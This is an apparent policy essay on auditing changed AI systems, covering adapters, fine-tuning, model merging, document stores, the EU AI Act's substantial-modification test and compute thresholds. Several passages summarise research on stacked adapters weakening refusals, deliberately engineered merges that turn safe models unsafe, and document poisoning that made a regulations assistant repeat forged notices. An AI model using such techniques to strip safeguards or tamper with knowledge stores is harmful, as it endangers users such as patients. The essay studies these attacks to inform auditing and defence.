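An adapter's influence can be wide even when its file is tiny. Take a table *W* with three rows and three columns, and a rank-1 adapter whose *B* is the column (1, 2, −1) and whose *A* is the row (0.1, 0.2, −0.1). Multiplying them gives

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.1 |

Six numbers have altered all nine entries of *W*. In general, an adapter of rank *k* for a table with *m* rows and *n* columns needs *k*(*m* + *n*) numbers instead of *mn*, so the reduction grows with the size of the table. Hu and colleagues attached rank-4 adapters to some of GPT-3's tables, and the adapter file was 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for the model.

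Adapters can weaken a model's refusals, since much of the previous section's evidence on fine-tuning came from them. An adapter's label is also a poor guide to its effects. In *Instruction-Tuned, but Not More Verifiable Instruction-Following* (2026), an adapter trained to make a model follow instructions did not improve the model's score on the researchers' test of that skill, but substantially changed its results on numerical reasoning. The size of this side effect varied with the base model and the adapter's settings, and in one case nearly vanished.

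The hospital's assistant is a harder case. The vendor tested *W* + *BA*, and the health-software firm tested its own fine-tuned parameters, *W*′, but neither tested *W*′ + *BA*, which is what the hospital runs.

A model can pass an audit with either of two changes alone and still fail with both, because the effects of the changes do not always add across layers. Within one layer they add, but between layers the network applies a step that does not preserve sums, such as turning every negative number into zero. In a simplified example, suppose a model refuses when an internal signal is above zero, and the signal for a dangerous request is normally 1.0. Fine-tuning lowers it by 0.6, and so does the adapter. Either change alone leaves 0.4, so the model still refuses. Together they lower the signal to −0.2, the next step turns it into zero, and the model no longer refuses.

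Experiments on merged models suggest that such combinations can make a model less safe, though not in every case. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, merged a harmless mathematical skill into several models. Two well-aligned models gave no more unsafe answers to a fixed list of harmful requests than before, while a weakly aligned one gave more. A model's score on the list was also a poor guide to how well it resisted a determined user. Two models with similar scores differed greatly once the testers adapted their prompts to each model, and much of the weakness this exposed was already present before the merge. A survey, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), warns that a merged model may behave unsafely in ways that none of its parent models did. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) shows that someone can cause this deliberately, using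 models that each keep their safety scores until they are merged.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that two agents, neither of which can reach a forbidden outcome alone, may be able to reach it together if the outcome requires something from each. For example, leaking patient records requires both a tool that can read them and a tool that can send outside messages. The proof concerns capabilities of this kind and does not apply directly to adapters. It shows that checking each part separately cannot, in general, guarantee that the combination is safe, but it doesn't show how often combinations fail.

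None of these works tests the hospital's arrangement, in which one company's adapter sits on another company's fine-tuned model. Only testing that combination would give direct evidence about it. Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, would want more than a test of the finished system. Such a test may reveal a failure without showing which component caused it, and usually no single company can see or control all the components. Testing the components separately is still useful for tracing a fault.

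### What can stand still long enough to test

An audit needs an exact version, and the three arrangements below differ in how much of one an auditor can pin down.

**An adapter switched on for one customer** is the easiest case to define. The auditor can record the model file, the adapter file, the strength at which the system applies it and the standing instructions, and the version stays the same until someone replaces one of them. The difficulty is that there can be too many versions to test easily. According to *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), companies run thousands of adapters on one shared model. A provider with 1,000 adapters has 1,000 versions to test, and 499,500 more if customers may use any two at once.

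The provider also cannot rely on ordinary use to reveal problems. *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (2026) notes that the number of variants is rising while the traffic to each one falls. A hundred conversations without a failure support only an upper limit of about 3 per cent on the failure rate, whereas 1,000 would support a limit of about 0.3 per cent. Some systems generate an adapter on demand from a description or a document, so there is no adapter file to audit beforehand.

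**When a document store changes daily**, an auditor can still test an exact version by copying one day's documents, index and search settings and running the system with them. *Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026) calls this combination of a fixed system and a particular collection a "deployed snapshot". Its main warning is that overall accuracy may hardly change after an update because as many answers get worse as improve. For a ward, it matters a great deal which answers got worse. The study also asks each question twice before the update and twice after, because a model's answers vary by chance and a difference between one answer before and one after would prove little.

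Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026), in *When Knowledge Changes*, tested more than 28,000 altered versions of retrieval systems. The changes included routine updates, new facts and irrelevant text. Between 4.9 and 10.2 per cent of the versions gave results inconsistent with the change. Their method, metamorphic testing, needs only a rule about how answers should respond to a change, not a correct answer for every question. For instance, a new protocol for one drug should leave answers about other drugs unchanged. A hospital could run such checks on every update, but it could not fully audit each day's collection.

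**A store that the public can edit** may change between the test and the next question. Someone may also edit it to cause a failure, so past snapshots are not a fair sample of future ones. The hospital can freeze a dated copy, as An and colleagues did with Wikipedia, which makes the version testable but leaves out the newest information. Or the auditor can assume the worst and test the system with documents that contain the harmful answer, as Indira Saravanan and Fraser did. That gives a rough estimate of how badly the system behaves when the store goes wrong, but not of how often that will happen.

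A system that saves its own past actions for later use has a similar problem, even when no one else edits what it stores. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found cases in which harmless stored experience changed an agent's response from safe to unsafe, because records of how to carry out tasks made the agent more likely to act when it should have held back.

### Auditing the admission process

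If the documents keep changing, the rules for admitting them may still be stable enough to audit. The auditor would then examine who may add a document, what checks it must pass and how the hospital withdraws it. This audit must show that *r*(θ, *c*, *D*) stays within the limit *L* for every *c* that the process could let through, rather than for a single *c* as in an ordinary audit. The auditor can test only some of these, and should include difficult cases, such as two protocols that contradict each other or an old one that nobody removed.

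Some organisations already work roughly this way. *AI-Assisted Knowledge Access for Legacy Enterprise Asset Management in Energy Operations* (Mercier, de Costa and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot assistant for engineering documents at Ontario Power Generation, a Canadian utility. Staff load new documents into a separate copy of the system, run a fixed set of questions and release the update only if it passes. The team reports that this reduced the faults introduced by updates, but gives no figures. *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (2025) proposes a system for an experiment at the physics laboratory CERN. Experts assign each document a type and a period of validity, and the system keeps dated versions of the collection and a record of every change. A period of validity would suit drug protocols well, since an expired protocol can be as dangerous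 as a false one.

Controlling which documents are admitted also protects against deliberate tampering. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) studied attacks on an assistant for building regulations. The assistant repeated forged notices of amendment in every case tested. The most effective defence was a list of approved documents with a digital fingerprint of each. The study recommends checking documents before they are indexed, because some systems extract descriptions that reach the model even after a filter has removed the original passages. It also recommends that a competent person confirm safety-critical values, because the assistant sounded equally confident when it was wrong.

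An and colleagues' results imply a serious limit to this approach. Even if a committee correctly approves every document, the system may still give unsafe answers, because the fault arises when a particular model combines a passage with a particular question. The process must therefore also test the assembled system, as the utility does, although the utility's fixed questions will miss faults that only other questions would reveal. The test results also apply only to the model in use, so if the firm supplies a new version, the same documents need testing with it again.

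An auditor also needs evidence that staff followed the rules, and ordinary retrieval software may not supply it. *ContextNest* (2026) points out that the basic retrieval method keeps no record of who wrote a document, whether someone altered it after it was loaded, or which version an answer was based on. Companies have to add such records themselves. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that products from four vendors, including Amazon and Google, log the retrieved documents, but someone could alter those logs without leaving a trace. The citations in the answers are even weaker evidence, because the model writes them. If the assistant told a nurse the wrong dose in March, the hospital might be unable to prove which protocol the assistant had used.

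## Substantial modification as a legal test

The experimental evidence can show how far an old audit supports claims about a changed system, but a regulator also needs a rule for which changes require a new assessment. The EU AI Act requires one when a system it classes as high-risk undergoes a *substantial modification*.

A system can be high-risk if it is a product covered by EU safety law, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product. It can also be high-risk if its intended purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement.

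Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a *conformity assessment*, which shows that the system meets the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act. These cover risk management, data governance, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Depending on the system, either the provider or an independent organisation called a notified body does the assessment. The completed assessment is the closest thing in the Act to an audited baseline.

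### What Article 3(23) requires

Under Article 3(23), a change to a high-risk system is a substantial modification if it meets three conditions:

1. Someone makes the change after the system has gone on the market or into service.
2. The change was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment".
3. The change either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

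A substantial modification requires a change to the system itself after release, but risk can rise without one. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), describes a hospital that uses AI systems from different vendors. One system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to set its alarm thresholds on the ward. The first vendor recalibrates the risk estimator on newer patients, under a plan declared in advance. Nobody has changed the ward system, but the same score no longer indicates the same level of risk as when the ward system was validated, so its warnings may get worse. Considered separately, neither system has undergone a substantial modification.

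The "not foreseen" condition exempts changes that the provider described and assessed beforehand. The same change can therefore be routine for one provider and substantial for another, depending on what each wrote in its assessment.

Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act covers changes where compliance "is affected". Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, more loosely describes changes that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. A recital can guide the reading of an article but cannot override it, so there is room for dispute over whether a possible effect on compliance is enough.

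Whether a fine-tuned model needs a new assessment could depend on whether the law covers changes that "may affect" compliance or only those that do affect it. Since nobody can reliably predict what fine-tuning will do to a model's safety, almost any fine-tuning "may affect" compliance. If compliance must actually be affected, the provider often has to test the changed system to find out whether the law requires a new assessment. This is circular, but a provider can reduce the problem by running a short set of tests before and after a change and doing the full assessment only if the results differ.

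The word "affected" also does not specify whether the change is for better or worse. Schnurr calls the definition direction-neutral and notes that it could even cover a change that takes a system out of the high-risk class. Read literally, it might also cover an unplanned gain in accuracy. The Act states its requirements in general terms and gives no number for the limit *L* on failures, so the provider has to set one in its own assessment.

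**The intended purpose changes.** The Act defines the intended purpose as the use the provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use", as stated in its instructions and technical documentation. A provider that describes the purpose narrowly has less to test at the start, but more of its customers' later uses will fall outside the description. Schnurr calls this a strategic choice because it determines, before anyone modifies the system, how the burden of reassessment will fall on the companies involved.

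The law counts a substantially modified system as a new system, whichever part of the third condition applies, and Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment. If another party made the change, that party may become the provider and be responsible for the assessment.

### Older product law and the Cyber Resilience Act

The drafters of the AI Act took the idea from EU product law. The Commission's *Blue Guide* (2022), a notice on how to apply that law, treats a changed product as new if it meets three criteria, which Schnurr sets out:

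- The change modifies the product's original performance, purpose or type, and the initial risk assessment did not foresee this.
- The nature of the hazard has changed, or the level of risk has increased.
- Someone makes the product available, or puts it into service where the relevant law covers that.

A modified product counts as new under the *Blue Guide* only if it meets all three conditions. A manufacturer that finds a new use for a machine without adding any hazard has therefore not made a new product, whereas under the AI Act an unforeseen change of purpose is enough by itself. Because the *Blue Guide* requires a changed hazard or a higher risk, a change that only improves safety does not qualify. The guide also allows companies to treat software updates that do not affect compliance as maintenance.

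The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) sets security requirements for hardware and software with a data connection. Its definition of a substantial modification is closer to the AI Act's, as the table shows.

| Law or guidance | Required effect on risk or compliance | Is a change of purpose enough by itself? | Where the "unforeseen" condition appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Compliance with the high-risk requirements is affected | Yes | In the definition |
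| *Blue Guide* | The hazard changes or the risk increases | No | In the first criterion |
| Machinery Regulation | A new hazard or a higher existing risk | No | In the definition |
| CRA | Compliance with the cybersecurity requirements is affected | Yes | In a recital |

The CRA matters here mainly because the Commission has explained how to apply its substantial modification test to software, in final but non-binding guidance published on 27 July 2026. The law firm Orrick's summary, *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), notes that the Commission may later advise on how the CRA and the AI Act fit together. A company that sells AI software for installation on customers' own machines may have to apply both laws' tests to the same update.

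According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, a manufacturer should check whether an update opens new routes for attack, makes new kinds of attack possible, or changes the likelihood or impact of known attacks. Under this test, the size of the update doesn't matter. For example, a "remember me" box on a login page is a small feature, but it can leave a login token on the device for someone to steal. The same principle suits AI models, because Nikkumbh and colleagues found that the size of a change to the parameters did not explain the damage to safety.

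The Commission is more lenient about security fixes. A fix that keeps the intended purpose and adds no new cybersecurity risk is not a substantial modification, "even where that update may introduce significant technical changes" (quoted in Lewis Silkin, 2026). According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act European Commission finalises guidance*, a fix may still count as a substantial modification under the final version if, for example, it alters data flows or adds interfaces that outsiders can reach, and this was not foreseen in the original risk assessment.

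The final guidance also limits the modifier's duties to the modified part if the modification does not affect the security of the whole product. The original manufacturer remains responsible for the rest. Cybersecurity Coalition's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* (2026) reports that, similarly, for products sold before the CRA applies, only the substantially modified part has to comply. The coalition, an industry group, had asked for this change.

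Schnurr thinks the CRA guidance is useful for the AI Act mainly as a method, because its thresholds concern only security. The method also has limits, since nobody can tell from an adapter's file which refusals it will weaken, whereas an engineer can usually find a new network interface in an update's design. Limiting the assessment to the modified part makes sense for a replaced software component, but is harder to apply to a fine-tuned network, which uses the same parameters for every task.

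Treating fixes leniently would also be risky for AI models. Seth and colleagues tried a crude repair on their clinical assistant, and it removed most of the assistant's remaining refusals. A provider that labelled this repair a safety patch and skipped the tests would have released a much worse model.

### Ferrario's account of identity

Ferrario (2026) argues in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* that applying Article 3(23) requires judging whether a system remains the same system over time. The Ship of Theseus raises the same problem: its owners replace its planks one by one until none of the originals remain. If a system's identity depended on its exact parts, every round of training would produce a new system.

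Ferrario instead adapts an account by the philosophers Massimiliano Carrara and Pieter Vermaas, who locate an artefact's identity in what it is designed to do and in the standards that its setting imposes. A system at time *t*₁ is the same system at *t*₂ if and only if

*F*₁ = *F*₂, *P*₁ = *P*₂ and *T*₁ = *T*₂

*F* is the system's function. *P* is its *trustworthiness profile*, the requirements it must meet to count as working properly, such as those for accuracy, fairness and explanations. *T* is its *trustworthiness level*, how well it meets those requirements at a given time. On this account, a system may remain the same after its provider rounds the model's parameters to fewer digits, which changes nearly all of them, but may become a different system if the provider connects new documents without changing the parameters.

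Function corresponds closely to the Act's intended purpose, and the profile corresponds roughly to the high-risk requirements as the provider has applied them. The Act refers to levels of accuracy and trustworthiness in several places but has no rule for combining measurements into an overall level. Ferrario also points out that the Act gives only a sufficient condition for a system to count as new, whereas his criterion defines exactly when a system remains the same.

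His main test case is a system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. A respiratory outbreak brings in many more older patients than the system's developers had prepared for. For about a month, the provider retrains the model overnight on new hospital data. It also adds fairness constraints to reduce differences between age groups, and a module that explains each decision by describing how the patient would have had to differ to get another result. Meanwhile, the hospital's data engineers make their own changes without the provider's oversight.

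Accuracy stays stable, but clinicians notice that the explanations now merely match the model's outputs, so they don't help in a conversation with a patient's family. The provider insists that the system is still the same. Many clinicians disagree and want a full reassessment.

Ferrario concludes that the system is probably no longer the same one. The fairness constraints and new explanations changed its profile, and the retraining probably reflects a fall in its level. The conclusion would be different if the provider had specified these changes in advance and the overall level had not fallen. The argument about the level is weaker, because Ferrario cites a drop in accuracy in his verdict but describes accuracy as stable when he presents the case.

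Article 3(23) probably gives the same answer. The purpose is unchanged, but useless explanations bear on the requirements for transparency and human oversight, and nothing in the case suggests that the original assessment covered the new module. Ferrario's account adds a way to settle the argument. If the provider had recorded what an explanation must do and how to measure it, the clinicians could compare the current system with that record. The provider could not answer them by pointing to accuracy, which was only one of its commitments.

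The provider has also licensed the system to twelve institutions, so if an investigation finds a fault at one hospital, the authorities have to decide whether the finding applies to the other eleven. Ferrario observes that the Act has no rule for deciding when two systems in use at the same time count as the same, and proposes comparing their functions, profiles and current levels. If the engineers' changes had altered the explanations at only one hospital, evidence from that hospital would not automatically apply to the others.

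### Where the account is too strict or too vague

Taken literally, the criterion is too strict, because no measured level stays exactly equal. Fraser and colleagues found that even repeating a test on an unchanged model can give a different score. A stable profile may also be undesirable. A provider that adds a useful fairness check changes *P*, so it has a new system and may have to pay for a new assessment. The rule could discourage improvements that the Act's drafters would presumably welcome.

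The level can also fall without anyone changing the system. If the outbreak alone makes the triage model less reliable, *T* has changed, and by Ferrario's criterion the model is now a different system. Article 3(23) does not apply, because only the patients have changed. The Act covers this case by requiring the provider to monitor the system after release. It seems more natural to say that the same system has become unreliable and needs attention.

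To deal with small fluctuations, Ferrario divides the level into a few plateaus. In his illustration, different combinations of accuracy and safety give a high, medium or low level, and the provider considers reassessment only when the system drops from one plateau to another. Suppose the high plateau requires at least 90 per cent accuracy and a safety score of at least 95 per cent. The provider would not consider reassessment if accuracy fell from 96 to 91 per cent, but would if it fell from 90.5 to 89.5 per cent. Any threshold produces such cases, but with this one the provider at least knows when to consider reassessment.

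Combining the measurements causes a more serious problem, because good results on some can hide a failure on another. Ferrario would accept a temporary decline on one dimension if the others remained high, since monitoring every dimension separately might set off too many alarms. But the Act's requirements apply separately, so a recruitment tool that discriminates against older applicants does not comply even if it has become faster and more accurate. An overall score would therefore need a minimum for each requirement.

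Ferrario leaves the choice of measurements and weights to the designers, who must declare and justify it, and proposes that regulators promote standard formats for reporting. A provider could still favour the measures on which its updates do well. Ferrario describes the framework as a conceptual lens rather than a tested compliance procedure, and concedes that nobody can anticipate every permissible change, especially for generative systems.

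### A recruitment system and five changes

Schnurr's recruitment case is easier to compare with the Act's wording. A retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs against a defined set of skills. The vendor has completed a conformity assessment for that purpose. The retailer's HR department later uses the system to assess existing staff for promotion. It adds performance reviews and attendance records as inputs, which the vendor had not used for training or validation, and a feature that analyses candidates' videos.

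Schnurr considers this likely to be a substantial modification if the original assessment did not anticipate it. Promotion is a different high-risk use from recruitment, and the new data and video feature may change the system's performance and risks. The change of purpose would probably be enough even if the retailer had added no data or features.

He then describes four less obvious changes and leaves them open. The answers below apply the definition to each.

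**More job roles.** The retailer still ranks outside applicants but now uses the system for every job it advertises, with the same software and type of data. If the assessed purpose was ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs, ranking accountants and regional managers changes that purpose. If the vendor had written "ranking job applicants", the purpose would be unchanged, although the system might perform just as badly on accountants. Schnurr asks for guidance on this kind of expansion, where the new use belongs to the same Annex III category as the old one. It is safer to read the stated context literally, because the vendor has evidence only for the jobs it tested.

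HR periodically retrains the model on the last twelve months of applications. The system's purpose stays the same, so whether this is a substantial modification depends on whether it affects compliance. Suppose the assessed system shortlisted 30 per cent of applicants under 50 and 28 per cent of those over 50, and after retraining the figures are 31 and 24, so the gap has grown from two points to seven. If the assessment allowed a gap of at most five points, the retraining clearly affects compliance. If it set no limit, the parties have to argue about whether the shift matters, and they may not discover the shift unless they test each group separately.

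**New scoring weights.** Using settings that the vendor provides, HR changes how much each factor counts and lowers the score needed for the shortlist. No code or training data has changed, but the results can change completely. Take one applicant who scores 9 for experience and 5 on a test, and another who scores 4 and 9:

| Weights for experience and test | First applicant | Second applicant | Shortlist with a cut-off of 7 |
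|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 7.0 | 6.5 | First applicant only |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 6.2 | 7.5 | Second applicant only |

With a cut-off of 6, both applicants reach the shortlist under either set of weights. The vendor can argue that it foresaw such changes because it built the settings, but only for the range it assessed. If it tested only the default weights, the fact that it made them adjustable does not show that every setting is safe.

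**A new underlying model.** The vendor replaces the system's general-purpose model with a newer version, and predictive accuracy changes significantly. For Schnurr, the answer depends on whether the original assessment anticipated such an update. If it did not, this is the clearest of the four cases. The new model has different parameters throughout, the old test results describe a model no longer in use, and the change in accuracy directly concerns one of the Act's requirements. Higher average accuracy would not settle the matter, because the new model could still be worse for some groups of applicants.

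The company can also affect compliance without any technical change. Schnurr includes organisational changes among those that can alter risk. For example, if recruiters used to read every rejected application and the retailer ends the practice to save time, human oversight is weaker even though the software hasn't changed.

To make these decisions more predictable, Schnurr proposes that the Commission publish criteria for significant changes in performance, a classification of changes by where they occur, and lists of examples that do and do not count. European medical-device guidance already combines examples with a flowchart. Schnurr would generally exempt routine updates, possibly with periodic checks on their combined effect. CERRE's series received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in a lenient rule, though CERRE states that the research is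 independent. Schnurr's concern that a strict rule would discourage improvements is still reasonable, as the case of added fairness checks illustrates.

### Assistants with no assessed purpose

The provider of a general-purpose assistant, such as a chatbot built on a large language model, may never have sold it as a high-risk system. In that case, there is no conformity assessment, and so no assessed purpose or list of planned changes to compare a modification with. Schnurr concludes that the substantial-modification rule, which depends on such a baseline, cannot work in the same way for these assistants.

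Another part of the Act covers a customer that turns such an assistant into a high-risk system by changing its intended purpose. This clearly applies when a company builds a tool that sends CVs to the assistant with fixed instructions and returns a ranked shortlist. The change of purpose is enough, even if the company does not modify the model it licensed.

Ordinary office use is harder to classify. Suppose a company gives all its employees the assistant for general work. HR staff still rank applicants themselves, but they use it to summarise CVs, and some ask it to compare candidates' skills and experience. Schnurr considers it unclear whether this use is close enough to recruitment to make the assistant high-risk. A summary can influence a decision if it leaves out a qualification, and a comparison comes close to a ranking. But if every such use made the assistant high-risk, many employers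 could become providers of high-risk systems because a few employees used it this way.

He raises the same doubt about a university whose teachers use an assistant to write exam questions and model solutions, then mark the papers by hand. A faulty model solution could lower every student's mark, although the assistant never sees a student's answer. Agents, systems that can plan and use tools with little supervision, may even take on a new use without anyone deciding that they should. An agent with access to a company's records might start screening applicants as a step in a broader task, though nobody deployed it for recruitment.

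The Commission's draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, released in May 2026, would address part of this problem. According to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a system's intended purpose would include high-risk uses if the provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude those uses. A sentence excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's examples promoted them. Providers would then have to either assess an assistant for high-risk work or clearly rule that work out. The draft rule concerns the provider's intent, so it does not settle what happens when employees gradually begin using a properly restricted assistant for recruitment.

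The hospital's assistant also lacks a baseline. Suppose it counts as a medical device that needs an outside assessment. The original developer audited a general-purpose model but did not complete a conformity assessment for advising nurses about doses. Article 3(23) therefore cannot settle whether the audit was still valid after the health-software firm fine-tuned the model. The firm would have to assess its product, including the vendor's adapter, as a new high-risk system.

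That assessment would give the firm a baseline for judging the hospital's changes. If the assessment had covered local drug protocols and the rules for adding them, the pharmacy's replacement files could be a planned change. If the firm had tested the assistant only without documents, connecting the protocols would be an unforeseen change. An and colleagues found that even safe documents can raise the rate of unsafe answers, so the firm would have good reason to check whether the change affects compliance.

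### When the rules apply

None of these conformity assessments is compulsory yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, an amendment adopted in 2026 and known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for the purposes listed in Annex III, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems* gives the original date for Annex III systems as 2 August 2026.

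One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The Commission had asked the European standards bodies to supply them by April 2025, then extended the deadline to August 2025, but the bodies missed both dates. In October 2026 they published one, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems, while the rest were still in development. Companies that follow these standards can presume that they meet the corresponding requirements of the Act. Without them, providers have less guidance on what compliance means, and therefore on whether a change has affected it.

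The Commission has also promised guidelines on substantial modification, but does not appear to have published even a draft by early December 2026. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Commission's May draft covers only which systems are high-risk, with further guidance on compliance to follow. In June, Schnurr still described the guidelines on modification as forthcoming. The product-law framework behind the *Blue Guide* is also under review, so the older test that companies might use in the meantime could change before the high-risk rules apply.

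## Training compute as a measure of change

The substantial-modification rule covers high-risk systems. It is hard to apply to a company that downloads a general-purpose model and trains it further, because such a model has no single intended purpose. For that case, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) rely on *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations in training. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers.

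### The one-third rule

Under the guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider of a new model only if its change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. (Systemic risk is the Act's term for the large-scale harm that the most advanced models could cause.) Because this is hard to judge, the Commission added an indicative criterion. It presumes a significant difference if

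*C*ₘ > *C*₀ / 3

where *C*₀ is the training compute of the original model and *C*ₘ is the compute that went into the modification.

Some developers keep *C*₀ secret. A modifier that doesn't know the figure and can't estimate it uses a third of a fixed threshold instead. The Act sets that threshold for models with systemic risk, and the Commission's guidelines set it for other general-purpose models.

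| What the modifier knows | The modification creates a new model above |
|---|---|
| The original training compute, *C*₀ | *C*₀ / 3 |
| Only that the original model has systemic risk | A third of 10²⁵, about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations |
| Only that it is another general-purpose model | A third of 10²³, about 3.3 × 10²² operations |

The presumption can be wrong in either direction, and the guidelines call for a case-by-case assessment. The European Commission's summary for companies states more bluntly that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. A company that gave a model a dangerous new ability with less compute would be unwise to rely on the summary. Neither document is binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines and has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

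Crossing the one-third threshold does not usually make a safety audit due. The modifier becomes a new provider, whose duties mostly concern documentation and copyright. If the original model had systemic risk, the modifier must also evaluate the new model and reduce its risks.

### The hospital's supplier as an example

Suppose the model that the health-software firm downloaded has 8 billion parameters, and the original developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). For many language models, the Commission accepts the approximation

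*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The original training therefore took 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations, and the threshold is a third of that, 2.4 × 10²³.

The firm fine-tunes the model with three passes over 20,000 questions and answers of 1,000 tokens each. This processes 60 million tokens and takes about 2.9 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 1/250,000 of the compute used in the original training. One of the chips in the Commission's examples, running at half its peak speed, would finish in just over an hour and a half, but would need about 15 years to reach the threshold.

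The number of parameters is the same in both calculations, so it cancels out, and the rule in effect compares amounts of data. The firm would need to train the model on five trillion tokens of clinical text to become a provider. The Commission chose a relative threshold partly so that a given amount of new data counts equally for large and small models.

If the developer had kept its figures secret and the firm couldn't estimate them, the threshold would fall to 3.3 × 10²² operations, about seven times lower. Customers will usually face a lower threshold when a developer withholds its figures, because a model that qualifies as general-purpose has normally used more than 10²³ operations. The firm in this example would still be more than 11,000 times below the lower threshold.

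When a reported compute ratio is close to the threshold, it may not show whether the true ratio is above or below it. The Commission accepts estimates of training compute with an error of up to 30 per cent. If both estimates are off by that much in opposite directions, a reported ratio of one third could mean a true ratio as low as 0.18 or as high as 0.62.

### When the original developer does the training

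The one-third rule applies only to companies other than the original developer. If the original developer keeps training its model, before or after release, the Commission treats the result as part of the same model's lifecycle. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) describes it as "never a new model". If the firm trains the example model for another 3.6 × 10²³ operations, half the original amount, it becomes the provider of a new model. The same training by the developer, or by a contractor acting for it, does not create a new model, even if every parameter matches what the firm would have produced.

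According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the Commission's draft of April 2025 would have treated a modified model as a distinct model if the modification used more than a third of the compute threshold for general-purpose models, regardless of who modified it. That threshold was then 10²² floating-point operations.

The Commission defends its broad view of a model's lifecycle by arguing that developers distil, quantise and merge models so often that nobody could say where one ends and the next begins. The original developer must also keep its documentation current and, for a model with systemic risk, assess the risks throughout the model's life. These duties make clear who is responsible, but they don't establish that last year's test results still hold. Under these rules, the developer of a model without systemic risk could retrain it heavily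 without having to do a new safety assessment.

It is also harder to tell who modified a model when a developer sells fine-tuning as a service, because the customer supplies the examples and the developer runs the training. The Commission suggests that the answer may depend on who controls the weights. If so, a fine-tune ordered through a paid interface could count as the developer's modification, while the same fine-tune of a downloaded model would count as the customer's.

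The final guidelines also dropped the draft's rule on modifications that push a model over the systemic-risk threshold. If a second company adds 2 × 10²⁴ operations to a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴, the total rises from just under the threshold to 1.1 × 10²⁵, which is above it. The draft would have made that company the provider of a model with systemic risk, but the final criterion probably doesn't, because the company added only 22 per cent to the original compute.

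### Thresholds in the United States

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which included a numerical rule for fine-tuning, but the governor vetoed it. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*). Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have produced a new covered model. A model fine-tuned with less compute would have been a "derivative" of the original.

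For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, the bill's minimum, this threshold was 30 per cent of the original compute, close to the European 33 per cent. But the bill's threshold was a fixed number, so if the original model had used 10²⁷ operations, California would have recognised a new model after 3 per cent more training compute, whereas the Commission would require a third more. Fine-tuning a model that started below 10²⁶ would apparently not have counted at all, however much compute it took. In his veto message, Governor Gavin Newsom asked whether compute was the right basis, or whether the state should "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors".

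California's later law, SB 53 of 2025, keeps the 10²⁶ threshold for frontier models and counts the developer's later fine-tuning towards it. The developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law sets no numerical threshold for substantial modification, but a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must explain in its published safety framework how it decides when a modification is substantial. California therefore requires new disclosures from original developers in cases where the Commission treats the modified version as the same model. But the law covers only companies that have used, or plan to use, that much computing power themselves, so the hospital's supplier could fine-tune a frontier model without reporting anything.

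New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act, which also used a threshold of 10²⁶, in June 2025. That version also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. The governor signed the act in December 2025 after the legislature's leaders agreed to amendments that would bring it closer to California's law.

### Why regulators like compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), gives four reasons for using compute to identify powerful models. More compute has generally meant more capable models. Developers can estimate it before training starts and know it before release. Outsiders, such as the company that rents out the chips, can check it without seeing trade secrets. Training costs also rise with compute, so a high threshold excludes small companies.

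The cost argument is strongest for the largest models. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $100 million, so a third of that compute would cost about $33 million. At the same price per operation, a third of 10²³ operations would cost about $33,000, which a small company could afford. Small companies fall outside the rule mainly because fine-tuning needs so little data.

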